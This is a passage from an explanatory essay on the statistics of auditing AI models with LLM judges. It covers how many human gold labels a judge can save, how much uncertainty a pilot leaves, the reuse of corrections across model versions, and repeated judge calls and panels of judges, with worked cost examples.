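Agreement hardly changes across the table, while ρ² falls by more than a third. Dorner and colleagues prove that for any agreement rate from 50% up to just below 100%, there is a judge with that agreement, no bias and a ρ² of zero. For example, if an assistant is right on 95% of questions and the judge passes 95% of answers at random, the judge agrees with the gold labels on 90.5% of answers. The judge's pass rate is exactly right, but the auditor doesn't know that and has to estimate the bias from gold labels, which takes as many labels as estimating the pass rate directly.

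High agreement doesn't make the judge's own scores reliable either. At 90% agreement, the judge can score a model up to 10 points too high or too low, so two models could appear in the wrong order unless their true scores differ by more than 20 points. Leading models often differ by two or three. The pattern of errors matters more than their number. Llama 3 70B answers 79% of the questions in the MMLU knowledge test correctly, but using its answers as the key considerably changed the ranking of ten leading models. A simulated key with random errors left the ranking almost intact, even though it was right only 60% of the time.

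Arawjo found the same problem with the agreement coefficients that researchers usually report. In simulations of five-point ratings, tests on uncorrected judge scores produced the most false alarms when two common coefficients were between 0.80 and 0.90, a range that textbooks call almost perfect. For pass/fail labels, the usual coefficient is Cohen's kappa, which measures how far agreement exceeds chance. A higher kappa reduced false alarms, but in one setting with a strongly biased judge, the false-alarm rate was still about 37% at a kappa of 0.81.

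Kappa is still a much better guide to the saving than raw agreement. In the audit, it falls from 0.65 to 0.49 as the assistant improves. For pass/fail labels, the square of kappa is never higher than ρ², so a developer who knows only kappa can use its square as a cautious estimate of ρ². For the two kappas in the audit, that gives 0.42 and 0.24. In Arawjo's simulations, a ρ² of 0.4 corresponded to a kappa of about 0.6, and a ρ² of 0.2 to a kappa of about 0.43.

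Dorner and colleagues propose balanced agreement, the average of sensitivity and specificity, which a judge can't raise by passing everything. Writing B for it, they prove that

4p(1 − p)(2B − 1)² ≤ ρ² ≤ |2B − 1|.

The stricter judge has a B of 0.85 for both versions of the assistant. That guarantees a ρ² of at least 0.31 for the old version but only at least 0.14 for the new one. In the paper's experiments, actual savings were closer to the lower bound than to the upper bound.

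### Experiments with the judges of 2024

Dorner and colleagues then measured ρ² on existing benchmarks and calculated the largest saving it would allow with unlimited judge calls. On MMLU, which has four options per question, the judges were GPT-4, Claude Sonnet and Llama 3 70B. Each judge answered the questions itself and marked an answer correct if it matched its own. The possible reduction in labels was below a factor of two, and often well below it, except when the flagship models of the day judged Llama 2 7B, a small and much weaker model. GPT-4 could not halve the labels needed even when judging Llama 3 70B, a weaker model.

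MT-Bench is closer to how most teams use judges. It contains open-ended requests, and experts compared six models' answers in pairs. Using GPT-4's choices between the same answers reduced the number of human labels needed by close to half for some models, but never by more than half. On TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, the saving stayed below half even when the strongest model in the comparison judged the weakest.

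Dorner and colleagues also reviewed earlier studies that applied corrected estimates to language models. In those studies, the gain in effective sample size was rarely above 50%, so the judge rarely saved more than a third of the labels.

The MMLU result is less general than it looks because the judge compares each answer with its own, which makes judging exactly as hard as answering. Judging may be easier when the judge can read the answer's reasoning or check the answer against a document.

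### When the judge makes fewer mistakes than the model

Dorner and colleagues accept this reply. They expect larger savings where evaluating an answer is much easier than producing it, or where developers have plenty of data to train a specialised judge. The limit does not apply to the audit at first, because the judge agrees with humans on 88% of answers and the assistant is right on only 80%.

Their theorem extends to such cases. If the judge makes at least ε times as many mistakes as the model, with ε between 0 and 1, then

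ρ² ≤ 1 − ε/2,

and the judge can reduce the number of human labels by at most a factor of 2/ε. A judge that makes half as many mistakes as the model can therefore save up to three quarters of the labels. In the audit, ε is 12/20, or 0.6, which would permit a factor of 3.3. The stricter judge achieves only 1.75, because many of its mistakes are false alarms mixed in with a modest number of real failures.

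The accuracy a judge needs for a given saving depends on the model's pass rate. The next table gives the lowest agreement at which each saving is possible. It assumes unlimited calls and the most favourable kind of judge, which catches every wrong answer and errs only by failing some right ones.

| Share of answers that humans pass | To save half | To save three quarters | To save 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
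| 50% | 83.3% | 92.9% | 97.4% |
| 80% | 86.7% | 95.0% | 98.3% |
| 92% | 93.2% | 97.6% | 99.2% |
| 98% | 98.1% | 99.4% | 99.8% |

The rows show why a stronger judge may save no more labels than its predecessor. If the next assistant is also better, the required agreement rises too.

Another reply is that a judge can report probabilities instead of pass/fail verdicts. Probabilities sort the answers into more groups, from almost certainly right to almost certainly wrong, so correctness varies less within each group. Dorner and colleagues tested this on MMLU with Llama 3.1 405B, using the probability it gave to the evaluated model's answer as the judge label. The probabilities always saved more human labels than the same judge's pass/fail verdicts. They reduced the number of labels needed by slightly more than a factor of two for Llama 3 70B, which is about 5 points less accurate than the judge.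 The reduction was less than a factor of two for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which is more accurate than the judge, and for the slightly weaker GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5.

The theory predicts the result for Claude. Recalibration adjusts the judge's probabilities so that answers given 70% are right 70% of the time. If the recalibrated probabilities assigned to the verdicts humans gave average no higher than p, the tuned estimate again saves at most half of the human labels. When the judge gives probabilities, however, Dorner and colleagues prove the limit only for the tuned estimate and leave open whether another unbiased method could do better.

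The limit also matters less to the many teams that don't evaluate frontier models, because companies often deploy a small, cheap model and can afford a much better one as its judge. The limit applies to cheap human labels too. If crowd workers' majority vote agrees with experts less often than the model being evaluated is right, their votes can't replace more than half of the expert labels.

### What newer judges and metrics have saved

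Gao and colleagues' August 2026 study of machine-translation metrics has the largest set of comparable measurements. For every pair of translation systems, they calculated the squared correlation between the human score differences and the metric's score differences on the same passages. They call the average over all pairs the prediction-powered saving ratio. It is the share of human labels that the metric would save in comparing two systems, given plenty of metric scores.

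The next table shows the best metric for each dataset. MetricX and the COMET family are neural models trained on human ratings of translations. GEMBA, which was available for three datasets, is the closest to a typical AI judge because it prompts a general language model. BLEU is an older measure that counts overlapping words.

| Translation data | Best metric | Saving with best metric | Saving with GEMBA | Saving with BLEU |
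|---|---|---|---|---|
| English–German, 2022 | MetricX | 15.5% | – | 1.3% |
| English–Russian, 2022 | MetricX | 13.5% | – | 1.4% |
| Chinese–English, 2022 | COMET-22 | 9.3% | – | 0.5% |
| English–Chinese, 2023 | CometKiwi | 18.6% | 9.0% | 0.3% |
| Japanese–English, 2023 | CometKiwi-XXL | 10.1% | 6.2% | 1.6% |
| Czech–Ukrainian, 2024 | MetricX-24 | 12.4% | 6.9% | 4.3% |

Trained metrics are clearly better than word-overlap metrics, yet the best of them saves less than a fifth of the labels. GEMBA saves less than a tenth and ranks near the middle on all three datasets. On the Japanese–English data, it came third of 35 metrics on a standard measure of how well a metric reproduces human comparisons of whole systems, but only 16th for labels saved. A metric can rank systems well because its errors average out over a thousand passages, but to save human labels, its scores have to track human scores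 on individual passages.

The savings fall short of half partly because differences between systems are harder to predict than single scores. Gao and colleagues also report the average correlation between metric and human scores within one system's output, which was between 0.40 and 0.57 for the best metric on each dataset. Squaring these averages suggests that an auditor who wants one system's average score could save roughly 16% to 32% of the human labels, which is more than when comparing systems but still well below half.

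These results can't confirm or overturn the factor-of-two limit. The human scores are graded rather than pass/fail and the quantity being estimated is a difference, so the limit's condition comparing agreement with the pass rate has no direct counterpart. The results do support the sceptics' practical expectation for subjective work such as translation. But the metrics and translations date from 2022 to 2024, so the results are weak evidence of what a judge built on a late-2026 model would save.

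Newer judges have some advantages. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) examined fifteen of them and found that cheap judges strongly favoured longer answers while frontier judges did not. Such a preference lowers ρ² because it affects some answers more than others. Adding more judges has limited benefit. Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, found that a panel of 32 reproduced the spread of human opinion about as well as two to four human labels per item.

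The prices study by Choi and colleagues provides a test with current models, although it was designed to answer a different question. In the 50 pairs on MMLU-Pro for which their backward calculation could never save money, ρ² was at most one half, so no unbiased method could have saved more than half of the labels. The pair with the lowest break-even price was again a strong judge with a weak model. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) also finds that a bias-corrected judge beats human labels alone only for some combinations of judge error rates and model accuracy.

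The judge saved much more, about three quarters of the labels, when Zhou and colleagues compared model versions on randomly chosen MMLU-Pro questions. On questions that exactly one version answered correctly, the two versions had an average accuracy of 50%, while the judge picked the correct version about 98% of the time. The extended limit permits large savings when the judge is, as here, far more accurate than the models it judges. An auditor can hope for similar savings if the judge has a reliable way to check answers that the assistant often gets wrong, but has little reason to expect them if the judge is only as capable as the assistant.

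## Whether a pilot can be trusted

How much a judge saves depends on ρ², which an auditor can estimate only by buying gold labels. Plans fixed in advance and plans built from prices therefore both start with a pilot, and the pilot's estimate of ρ² has sampling error. In a small pilot, that error can be as large as the saving.

### How far a pilot can miss

The usual interval for a correlation comes from the statistician Ronald Fisher. It converts the correlation r in the pilot to

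z = ½ ln((1 + r)/(1 − r)),

which has a standard error of about 1/√(n − 3) whatever the true correlation. The auditor moves 1.96 standard errors to either side of z and converts both ends back to correlations.

Suppose a pilot of 50 answers estimates the stricter judge's correlation at exactly its true value, 0.656. The interval for ρ² still runs from 0.21 to 0.62. With unlimited judge calls, the audit needs (1 − ρ²) × 683 gold labels, so the pilot would put the number needed anywhere from about 260 to 540, while the true number is 390.

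Fisher's formula assumes normally distributed data and is only approximate for yes/no labels. It is too optimistic for this judge because the correlation depends on a few disagreements. A pilot of 50 contains six disagreements on average, but more than a quarter of such pilots contain either three or fewer or nine or more.

The bootstrap avoids this assumption. The auditor draws 50 answers at random from the pilot, with replacement, keeping each answer's human and judge labels together, and recalculates the number of gold labels needed. After several thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the results form an interval. This interval also reflects uncertainty in the pass rate, which Fisher's interval leaves out. But resamples can't contain a type of error that was absent from the pilot, such as wrong passes if the judge made none there.

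The last column of the table shows roughly what the bootstrap should give for a typical pilot.

| Labels in the pilot | ρ², by Fisher's interval | Gold labels needed, by Fisher's interval | Gold labels needed, by the bootstrap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.21 to 0.62 | 260 to 540 | 150 to 600 |
| 200 | 0.32 to 0.53 | 320 to 460 | 270 to 500 |
| 800 | 0.38 to 0.48 | 355 to 425 | 330 to 450 |

A pilot of 800 is larger than the whole human-only audit and still leaves a range of about 120 labels.

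A wrong forecast makes the audit less precise but doesn't invalidate its interval. If the auditor buys 260 labels when the audit needs 390, the margin is 3.7 points instead of 3. For a yes-or-no question, the same shortfall lowers the power from 80% to about 63%. Buying 540 labels instead of the necessary 390 wastes $750 at $5 per label.

Pilots can also be biased. Kim warns that a pilot may overestimate ρ² because it is small, because someone fitted the judge to it, or because its items don't represent the full evaluation, and that the study will then have too few human reviews. An unrepresentative pilot is easy to create by accident. The stricter judge would have a ρ² of 0.49 on a pilot with equal numbers of right and wrong answers, but only 0.20 on an assistant that is right 95% of the time. The auditor can correct for this by taking only the judge's sensitivity and specificity from such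 a pilot and using them to calculate ρ² at the expected pass rate.

Small pilots are also a poor basis for accepting or rejecting a judge. Arawjo advises researchers whose judge has a ρ² below 0.2 either to analyse the human labels alone or to improve the judge and test it again on separate data. But Arawjo's minimum is 30 gold labels per system. With 30 labels, a measured ρ² of 0.2 has a Fisher interval from 0.01 to 0.48, so the judge could be useless or better than the auditor's.

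### When tuning does more harm than good

The tuned estimate has an implicit pilot, because it estimates the judge's weight λ from the same gold labels that it averages. In large samples the error in λ doesn't matter, and the tuned estimate is never worse than gold labels alone. *No Free Lunch* (Mani, Xu and colleagues, 2026) analyzes what happens in small samples.

For normally distributed labels and unlimited judge calls, they find that the variance is exactly

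(σ²/n) × (n − (n − 2)ρ²)/(n − 1).

This is below σ²/n, the variance of gold labels alone, only if

ρ² > 1/(n − 2).

For the judge to improve the estimate, ρ² must exceed 0.056 with 20 gold labels and 0.021 with 50. A judge whose verdicts are pure noise always makes the estimate slightly worse, because the estimated λ is never exactly zero.

Many analysts use cross-fitting to avoid estimating λ on the same labels they apply it to. They split the gold labels in half, estimate λ on each half, apply it to the other half, and average the two results. The threshold then rises to 1/(n/2 − 2), or 0.125 with 20 labels, because each estimate of λ uses half as many labels.

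For other kinds of data, Mani and colleagues give an exact variance for the cross-fitted version:

σ²/n − c²/(nv) + E[(ĉ − c)²]/(nv) + 2d²/(n²v²).

Here c is the covariance between gold and judge labels, ĉ is its estimate from half the gold labels, and v is the variance of the judge labels. The second term is the gain from the judge. The third is the loss from misestimating the covariance. The fourth arises because the two averaged results each use both halves and so are not independent. For pass/fail labels, d equals c(1 − 2q), where q is the judge's pass rate. The tuned estimate does worse than gold labels alone whenever the last two terms together exceed the gain.

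In the ordinary audit, the stricter judge starts to help at about 14 gold labels. With 390 labels, the loss raises the variance by about 2%, which the auditor can make up with eight or nine more labels. In the search for dangerous answers, which make up 1% of the total, the judge's ρ² is 0.05. The rule for normal data gives 44 labels as enough for the judge to help, but the exact formula gives about 270. Half of those 270 labels contain one or two dangerous answers on average, too few to show how the judge treats them.

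Mani and colleagues found the same gap in their experiments. They drew small samples 50,000 times from a protein dataset with yes/no labels and predictions based on AlphaFold. The correlation was 0.81, so by the rule for normal data, the cross-fitted estimate should have been ahead from about eight labels, but it needed 20. The ordinary version, which uses all the labels for both jobs, needed 10. On a dataset of galaxies, the cross-fitted estimate needed 12 labels and the ordinary version needed 6.

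The ordinary version instead gave intervals that were too narrow. With 20 labels from the protein data, they contained the true value only 87% of the time, less often than the cross-fitted intervals or those from gold labels alone. Mani and colleagues prove that the standard formula always gives a smaller variance than it would for the gold labels alone, even if the judge is pure noise, so a narrower interval isn't evidence that the judge helped. This matters little for the main audit, but it matters for a breakdown into languages with 20 labels each, where cross-fitting or dropping the judge is safer.

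### What a pilot costs

The published tests of the sample-size formula used pilots that few auditors could afford. Chen and colleagues planned studies on three medical datasets from pilots of 727 cells, 748 patients and 5,090 images. Without predictions, the studies would have needed 785, 187 and 1,334 labels, so the first pilot was almost as large as the full study and the other two were about four times as large. These pilots cost nothing because every item already had a label. Even with pilots this large, Chen and colleagues noticed planning noise in the blood pressure study. Their results show that the formula works when its inputs are good, but not that 50 labels are enough to estimate those inputs well.

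A pilot requires extra labels only if the auditor discards the ones it produced. The stricter judge saves at most 293 of the 683 labels, so the net saving is at most 243 after discarding a pilot of 50 labels and at most 93 after discarding a pilot of 200. In the search for dangerous answers, the judge saves at most 77 of 1,522 labels, so even a modest separate pilot would use more labels than the judge could save.

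A pilot adds almost no cost if its labels count towards the final estimate, because the auditor would have bought them anyway. As with any labels used for the correction, the pilot's labels must come from a random sample of the answers under audit, and the judge must not change afterwards. The pilot must also be smaller than the total number of labels required, since a team that needs 150 labels gains nothing from a pilot of 200.

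A team that has already used the same judge on similar answers may not need a pilot. It can reuse the earlier ρ², as Angelopoulos and colleagues did in their most successful experiment, and check it as the new labels come in.

### Planning low and correcting midway

The simplest protection against an unlucky pilot is to plan from the low end of the interval for ρ². With Fisher's interval, that means 540 labels after a pilot of 50 and 460 after a pilot of 200. The larger pilot is worthwhile if its labels count toward the total, because it reduces the safety allowance from 150 labels to 70. The low end of a 95% interval is a cautious choice when falling short would only make the margin of error slightly wider. An auditor who accepts a one-in-five chance of falling short could plan for about 490 labels after the smaller pilot and 440 after the larger one.

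A better protection is to revise the plan during the audit. In 1945, Charles Stein published a two-stage procedure of this kind, which uses the first sample to estimate the variance and that estimate to set the size of the second sample. Janet Wittes and Erica Brittain brought the idea to clinical trials in 1990. They called it an "internal pilot" because the first patients are part of the trial.

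In the audit it could work as follows:

1. Humans label 200 random answers, and the auditor makes a provisional plan for 440.
2. After 300 labels, the auditor recalculates the variance that remains once the judge has received its best weight, σ²(1 − ρ²). In the example this is 0.091.
3. The new total is 1.96² times that variance, divided by 0.03². A value of 0.091 gives about 390 labels, so humans label 90 more. A value of 0.11 would give about 470.
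4. The auditor stops at the new total, or at a maximum set beforehand.

Recalculating the variance directly catches a wrong guess about the pass rate as well as a wrong ρ². The auditor should write down the rule in advance and base the new total only on the variance, not on whether the assistant seems to be passing. The final interval will still be slightly too narrow on average, because the audit ends earlier when the estimated variance happens to be low. This effect is negligible with hundreds of labels, whereas a confidence sequence, which needs no pilot, would more than double the number of labels.

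Even with all 390 labels, the auditor's interval for the required number would still extend about 90 to either side. But the margin changes only with the square root of the number of labels, so an error of 90 labels moves a 3-point margin by about a third of a point. Beyond a few hundred labels, it isn't worth trying to estimate ρ² more precisely.

### Carrying the correction over to the next model

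Assistants change often, so buying several hundred gold labels for every version soon becomes expensive. Whether old labels can correct a new version's scores depends on which property of the judge stays the same.

On the old version, the judge passed 76% of answers when humans passed 80%, so the correction was +4 points. Suppose the new version is right on 92% of questions and the judge keeps its sensitivity of 0.90 and specificity of 0.80. The judge passes 84.4% of the new answers, and adding 4 points gives 88.4%, which is 3.6 points too low. The same judge underestimates accuracy by more on the new version because there are fewer wrong answers for it to pass and more right ones for it to fail.

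*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* proposes to carry over the sensitivity and specificity instead. The correction is the backward calculation from the discussion of prices, which epidemiologists know as the Rogan–Gladen estimator. In the example it gives

(0.844 − 0.20) / (0.90 − 0.20) = 0.92,

which is correct. Simulations in the same work fixed the true pass rate of the test answers at 50% and varied that of the labelled answers from 25% to 75%. The Rogan–Gladen estimate stayed unbiased throughout, while the corrected estimate drifted as the two rates moved apart.

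The method also comes with a rule for splitting the gold labels between right and wrong answers. The researcher first collects a pilot of about 10 answers of each kind, which count towards the total, and estimates the judge's two error rates. The number of wrong answers to label is then

(1/q − 1) × √κ

times the number of right ones, where q is the judge's pass rate and κ is its error rate on wrong answers divided by its error rate on right ones. For the stricter judge, κ is 0.20/0.10, or 2, so a budget of 400 gold labels should cover about 277 right answers and 123 wrong ones. An error rate based on 10 answers is very rough, but the square root dampens its effect.

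This rule is hard to follow in a new audit because nobody knows which answers are wrong until humans have labelled them. With a 20% failure rate, finding 123 wrong answers takes about 615 gold labels. Searching only among the answers the judge failed would be quicker but would ruin the estimate of how often the judge passes wrong answers. The rule suits teams that have an archive of answers with known verdicts.

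The method also needs more labels for the first version. With a random sample and unlimited judge calls, a 3-point margin takes about 900 gold labels, compared with 390 for the tuned estimate. If every version is right on about 80% of questions, reuse needs fewer labels overall starting with the third version, when fresh labels for each version would total 1,170.

In *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) compare the two approaches when both have fresh labels. They prove that in large samples even the untuned corrected estimate has a lower variance than the Rogan–Gladen estimate, unless the judge is perfect. The tuned estimate is better still. In simulations with a judge whose sensitivity and specificity were both 0.6, the Rogan–Gladen intervals were about ten times as wide as the tuned ones.

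Their real data were 414 to 494 human votes on each of three pairs of models from Chatbot Arena, with GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 as judges. They used a tenth of the votes as gold labels and repeated the analysis on 1,000 random splits. The 90% intervals were 0.27 to 0.30 wide for the tuned estimate, 0.35 to 0.44 for the corrected estimate and 0.76 to 0.96 for Rogan–Gladen. The Rogan–Gladen intervals are almost useless, since a win rate always lies between 0 and 1. But with no judge, the standard formula gives a width of only about 0.23 to 0.26 for the same 41 to 49 human votes, so these weak judges appear to have saved no human labels under any method.

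This comparison settles the choice for an auditor who will label the new version anyway. It doesn't test reuse, the main reason to accept the wider intervals. In its lay summary, *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* describes calibration on human labels as "often, though not always" more reliable for the same labelling budget.

### Whether a judge treats every model alike

Reuse is safe only if the judge passes right answers and fails wrong ones at the same rates for every model. Data from Chen, Lu and colleagues give reason to doubt that it does. GPT-4o-mini's specificity was 0.74 when Claude Opus 4 was compared with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 0.44 when it was compared with Qwen3-235B. Each figure rests on only about 25 votes, though, so chance may explain part of the difference.

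Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, calculated the damage when the rates differ. Write J for sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, which is 0.70 for the auditor's judge. If the true pass rate of the new model is p, reusing the old model's labels biases the estimate by

(p × change in sensitivity − (1 − p) × change in specificity) / J.

Suppose the new version writes longer answers, and the judge's sensitivity drops from 90% to 87%. The estimate for the new version would be 88.1% instead of 92%. This 3-point drop causes a 3.9-point error, which is larger than the audit's margin, and more labels from the old version can't reduce it. A weaker judge has a smaller J, so the same drop would cause a larger error.

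No cleverer formula avoids dividing by J here. Fiedler shows that adapting the tuned estimate to reuse labels from another model requires the weight λ to equal 1/J, which gives the Rogan–Gladen estimate again. In the audit, λ would rise from 0.61 to 1.43. Reusing labels therefore gives a great deal of weight to a poor judge that would receive little with fresh labels.

Fiedler tested reuse on MMLU-Pro questions answered by two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B. The judges, Mistral Large and Gemma 4 31B, read each model's reasoning without its final answer. The gold labels covered a third of the questions and, in the reuse condition, only Qwen's answers to them. The table shows Gemma 3's lead over Qwen in percentage points, with Mistral Large as the judge.

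| | Biology | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| True lead | +4.8 | +0.3 |
| Raw judge scores | −12.7 | −4.6 |
| Rogan–Gladen, labels reused from Qwen | −33.0 | −8.9 |
| Tuned estimate, fresh labels for each model, same total | +14.9 | −0.9 |

In both subjects, the interval for the reused labels lay entirely below zero, so the analysis showed a clear advantage for the wrong model. In biology, the judge Mistral Large accepted 99% of Qwen's right answers but only 75% of Gemma 3's. The second judge produced the same pattern.

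The tuned estimate with fresh labels picked the right model in biology but exaggerated its lead. Fiedler ran it with each judge at two label budgets, and three of the four intervals missed the true value. All four runs used the same random division of the questions, so the misses may reflect one unlucky draw more than a fault in the method.

Fiedler recommends comparing J between the models before reusing labels, but considers a small difference necessary but not sufficient for reuse. On the mathematics questions, reuse failed even though the interval for the difference in J, based on about 430 labels for each model, included zero. Comparing the sensitivities separately would have given a warning for Mistral Large, which passed 89% of Gemma 3's correct answers and 95% of Qwen's.

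Such checks need gold labels for the new model's answers, and reusing the old correction was meant to avoid collecting them. To detect a drop in sensitivity from 90% to 87% with 80% power, the auditor would need about 1,770 right answers from each version. Measuring the new version afresh to within 3 points takes about 228 gold labels, so it is cheaper to replace the old correction than to prove that it still holds.

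Human errors can make the measured rates change even if the judge doesn't. Choi and colleagues note that sensitivity and specificity measured against imperfect raters measure agreement with those raters, not with the truth. If raters got 5% of answers wrong at random, the stricter judge's specificity of 80% would appear as 68% for the old version and 54% for the new one, because more of the answers that raters failed would be right in the new version's case. Choi and colleagues show how to correct for this if the raters' error rates are known and their errors are unrelated to the judge's, but both conditions are hard to meet.

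Old labels still help with planning, because the old sensitivity and specificity give a first guess at ρ² for the new version. They also remain fully usable when the judge changes and the assistant doesn't. As Fiedler notes, the auditor can run the new judge on the answers that humans have already labelled, paying only for the judge calls. But if the auditor tries ten judges and keeps the one that agrees best with those labels, the estimate of its ρ² will be too high, and the auditor will need a fresh sample for the correction.

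## Whether repeated judge calls or repeated human votes are worth buying

Every plan so far buys one judge call per answer and one human vote per gold label. An auditor with money left for the judge could have it score more answers, call it again on the same answers, or add another judge. Scoring more answers only brings the number of gold labels needed closer to the floor of (1 − ρ²) × 683. Repeated calls and additional judges can lower that floor by raising ρ².

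### Calling the same judge again

A language model's output is partly random, so the same judge may pass an answer on one call and fail it on the next. Averaging several calls reduces this noise, but not errors that the judge makes on every call, such as treating a false claim as true or favoring longer answers.

Write ν for the share of the variance in the judge's scores that is noise between calls. The average of k calls has 1 − ν + ν/k times the variance of a single call, and its covariance with the gold labels is unchanged. Therefore

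ρ² with k calls = (ρ² with one call) / (1 − ν + ν/k).

Suppose ν is one fifth for the stricter judge. Its ρ² rises from 0.43 with one call to 0.48 with two and 0.51 with five, but never exceeds 0.54. Even unlimited free calls would lower the floor only from 390 gold labels to 316. Each repeat also raises the cost of judging an answer, and the cost formula accounts for both this and the higher ρ².

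| Calls per answer | ρ² | Gold labels | Judged answers | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.43 | 411 | 5,640 | $2,167 |
| 2 | 0.48 | 387 | 4,140 | $2,102 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 382 | 3,460 | $2,116 |
| 5 | 0.51 | 382 | 2,760 | $2,185 |
| 10 | 0.52 | 393 | 2,060 | $2,379 |

A second judge call per answer saves $65, or 3%, but the total cost is higher with five calls than with one. Repeats save more when gold labels are expensive or answers are scarce. At $50 per label, five calls per answer are best and save about $1,900 out of $20,150. If the log holds only 2,000 answers, three calls per answer lower the total from $2,320 to about $2,190.

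The auditor can measure ν without gold labels by running the judge twice on the same answers. For pass/fail verdicts, ν is the share of answers on which the two runs disagree, divided by 2q(1 − q), where q is the judge's pass rate. In the example, the runs would disagree on about 7.3% of answers. At the audit's prices, a second call on every answer is worth buying only if the runs disagree on more than about 4.5%.

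A cheaper design repeats the judge calls only on answers that humans label. Noise between calls affects the estimate most on these answers, because it averages out over the thousands of others. The estimate stays unbiased because the average of eight calls has the same expected value as one call. Using the majority verdict of the eight calls instead would change the expected value and bias the estimate. With eight calls on each labelled answer, one on each of about 6,070 others, and the weight λ adjusted to match, the audit needs about 350 gold labels and costs about $1,930.

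A judge that reports probabilities may provide part of this gain in a single call. In *Beyond Hard Labels*, Wang and Li (2026) asked three language models for the probability of each category when classifying news sentences, online comments and reports of protests. They compared using the full probabilities with using only the top category, and corrected both with the same human labels. Under the correction closest to the tuned estimate, at small labelling budgets, keeping the probabilities saved 6–12% of the human labels on news sentences, 7–11% on protest reports and 0–6% on hate-speech comments.

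When there are no gold labels, judging new items is nearly always better than repeating calls on old ones. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) shows why by breaking down the variance of an average score. More calls reduce the error from noise between calls, whether they go to old items or new ones, but only new items reduce the error from variation between items. On MMLU, where an answer key replaces the judge, variation between items accounted for about 80% of the variance. Asking every question three times gave 1.6 to 2.4 times the error of a plan that spent the same budget on new questions and, once those ran out, on new wordings of the prompt.

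### Adding a different judge

The formula for repeated calls also covers a panel of equally good judges. If the scores of any two judges have a correlation of R, the average of J judges has a ρ² of

(ρ² of one judge) / (R + (1 − R)/J).

Two calls to the auditor's judge have an R of 0.8. Suppose a second judge is equally good and costs the same, and its scores correlate with the first judge's at 0.6. Calling each judge once gives a ρ² of 0.54, which the first judge alone could only approach with endless repeats, and lowers the cost of the audit to about $1,900. If the second judge costs more than about 10 cents a call, using it on every answer costs more than it saves.

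How much a panel helps therefore depends on how many errors its judges share. Li and colleagues measured this for 32 judges on three language inference tests, which involve tasks such as deciding whether one sentence follows from another. Each item had 100 human labels, so they could measure how far each judge deviated from the distribution of those labels. Their figures imply that averaging five judges would leave 45–54% of the variance of one judge's deviations, and that averaging an unlimited number of similar judges would still leave 32–42%. Doubling the panel from 32 to 64 judges would add the equivalent of at most 0.12 human votes per item.

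Reordering the answer options didn't yield independent errors either. When Li and colleagues tried it, the judges changed some of their verdicts, but in 86 of 91 comparisons the new verdicts shared more errors with the other judges than they would have if verdicts had changed at random at the same rate.

The most accurate models often make the same mistakes, so a panel of them can be redundant. Li and colleagues started with the five or seven most accurate judges and replaced one or two with judges that ranked between 15th and 32nd individually. This raised the panel's accuracy by 0.1 to 1.1 percentage points and made its errors more varied. They searched for better panels and scored them on the same items, which inflates the measured gains, so an auditor should expect smaller gains on new items.

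Li (2026), in *Calibrate, Don't Curate*, goes further and advises against dropping weak judges. The study combined the verdicts of 38 to 174 judges on four benchmarks, used half of the labelled pairs to convert the combined verdicts into probabilities, and tested those probabilities on the other half. Keeping only the five most accurate judges raised the log loss, a penalty for giving the right answer a low probability, by 19% to 123% compared with the full panel. The full panel's advantage appeared with as few as 20 labels, although the calibration method worked much better from about 30. Keeping the top ten was slightly better than using the full panel on one benchmark, where two judges did worse than chance.

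The theory behind this advice is sound. With the right weights, an extra judge can't worsen the best possible prediction, and a negative weight can make use of a judge that is usually wrong. The reported losses are harder to believe. On the JudgeBench benchmark, the full panel's loss was 0.016, which corresponds to giving the right answer a probability of about 98%. Before calibration, the same panel picked the right answer for only 74% of pairs. Calibration usually changes the predicted probabilities without changing which answer is rated higher, so it can't ordinarily produce such a large improvement. One possible explanation is that most correct answers were coded the same way in the data and the calibration was fitted to that pattern.

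The study also left out the price of the calls and measured predictions for single items, while the audit estimates an average. At 2 cents each, 38 judges would cost 76 cents per answer. They would beat the single judge in the audit only if their combined ρ² were at least about 0.80.

Messing's analysis of safety ratings supports panels less strongly than its results suggest. Three judges rated 141 responses from four AI systems. Using three judges and three prompts instead of one of each cut the standard error by 49% at nine times the cost. But the analysis had no gold labels, and differences in the judges' overall strictness accounted for 44% of the variance of the average score. The audit's correction already removes a judge's overall strictness, so only the variance from judges disagreeing about particular responses, 17% in this case, affects ρ².

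### Choosing among judges at different prices

An expensive judge can score just some of the answers. *Multiple-Prediction-Powered Inference* (Cowen-Breen, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) extends the tuned estimate to several judges with different prices. Its method, MultiPPI, uses the gold-labelled items to estimate how strongly each judge correlates with humans and with the other judges. It then chooses how many items to send to each judge or combination of judges, and how much weight to give the scores. The result can be a cascade in which the cheapest judge scores the most answers, a more expensive one scores some of them to correct it, and humans correct the expensive one.

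The best choice of judge depended on the budget in all three tests. The first test estimated how often people preferred one model's answers to another's on Chatbot Arena. With little money for judge calls, Gemini 2.5 Flash alone was the best of the simpler plans, and with more money, using Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro together was best. Pro alone was never the best plan. It cost more than Flash and correlated no better with the human votes.

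In the second test, Gemini 2.5 Pro checked mathematical solutions after 125, 250, 375 or 500 words of reasoning. Longer reasoning made its judgments correlate better with the true labels and was worth the cost at larger budgets, but it didn't generally make the judge less biased. That matters little here, since the correction removes a constant bias.

MultiPPI had a lower error than every simpler plan at every budget tested, but Cowen-Breen and colleagues gave each plan 250 gold labels at the start and varied only the money for judge calls. The tests therefore show how to divide that money, but not how many gold labels a mixture of judges would save. In the third test, which checked facts in biographies, the gold labels came from repeated calls to Gemini 2.5 Pro, not people.

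For the audit, this suggests trying several judges on the pilot's answers before paying for thousands of calls. Correcting the scores of the judge that does best there still requires fresh labels.

### Methods that reduce judge noise but not bias

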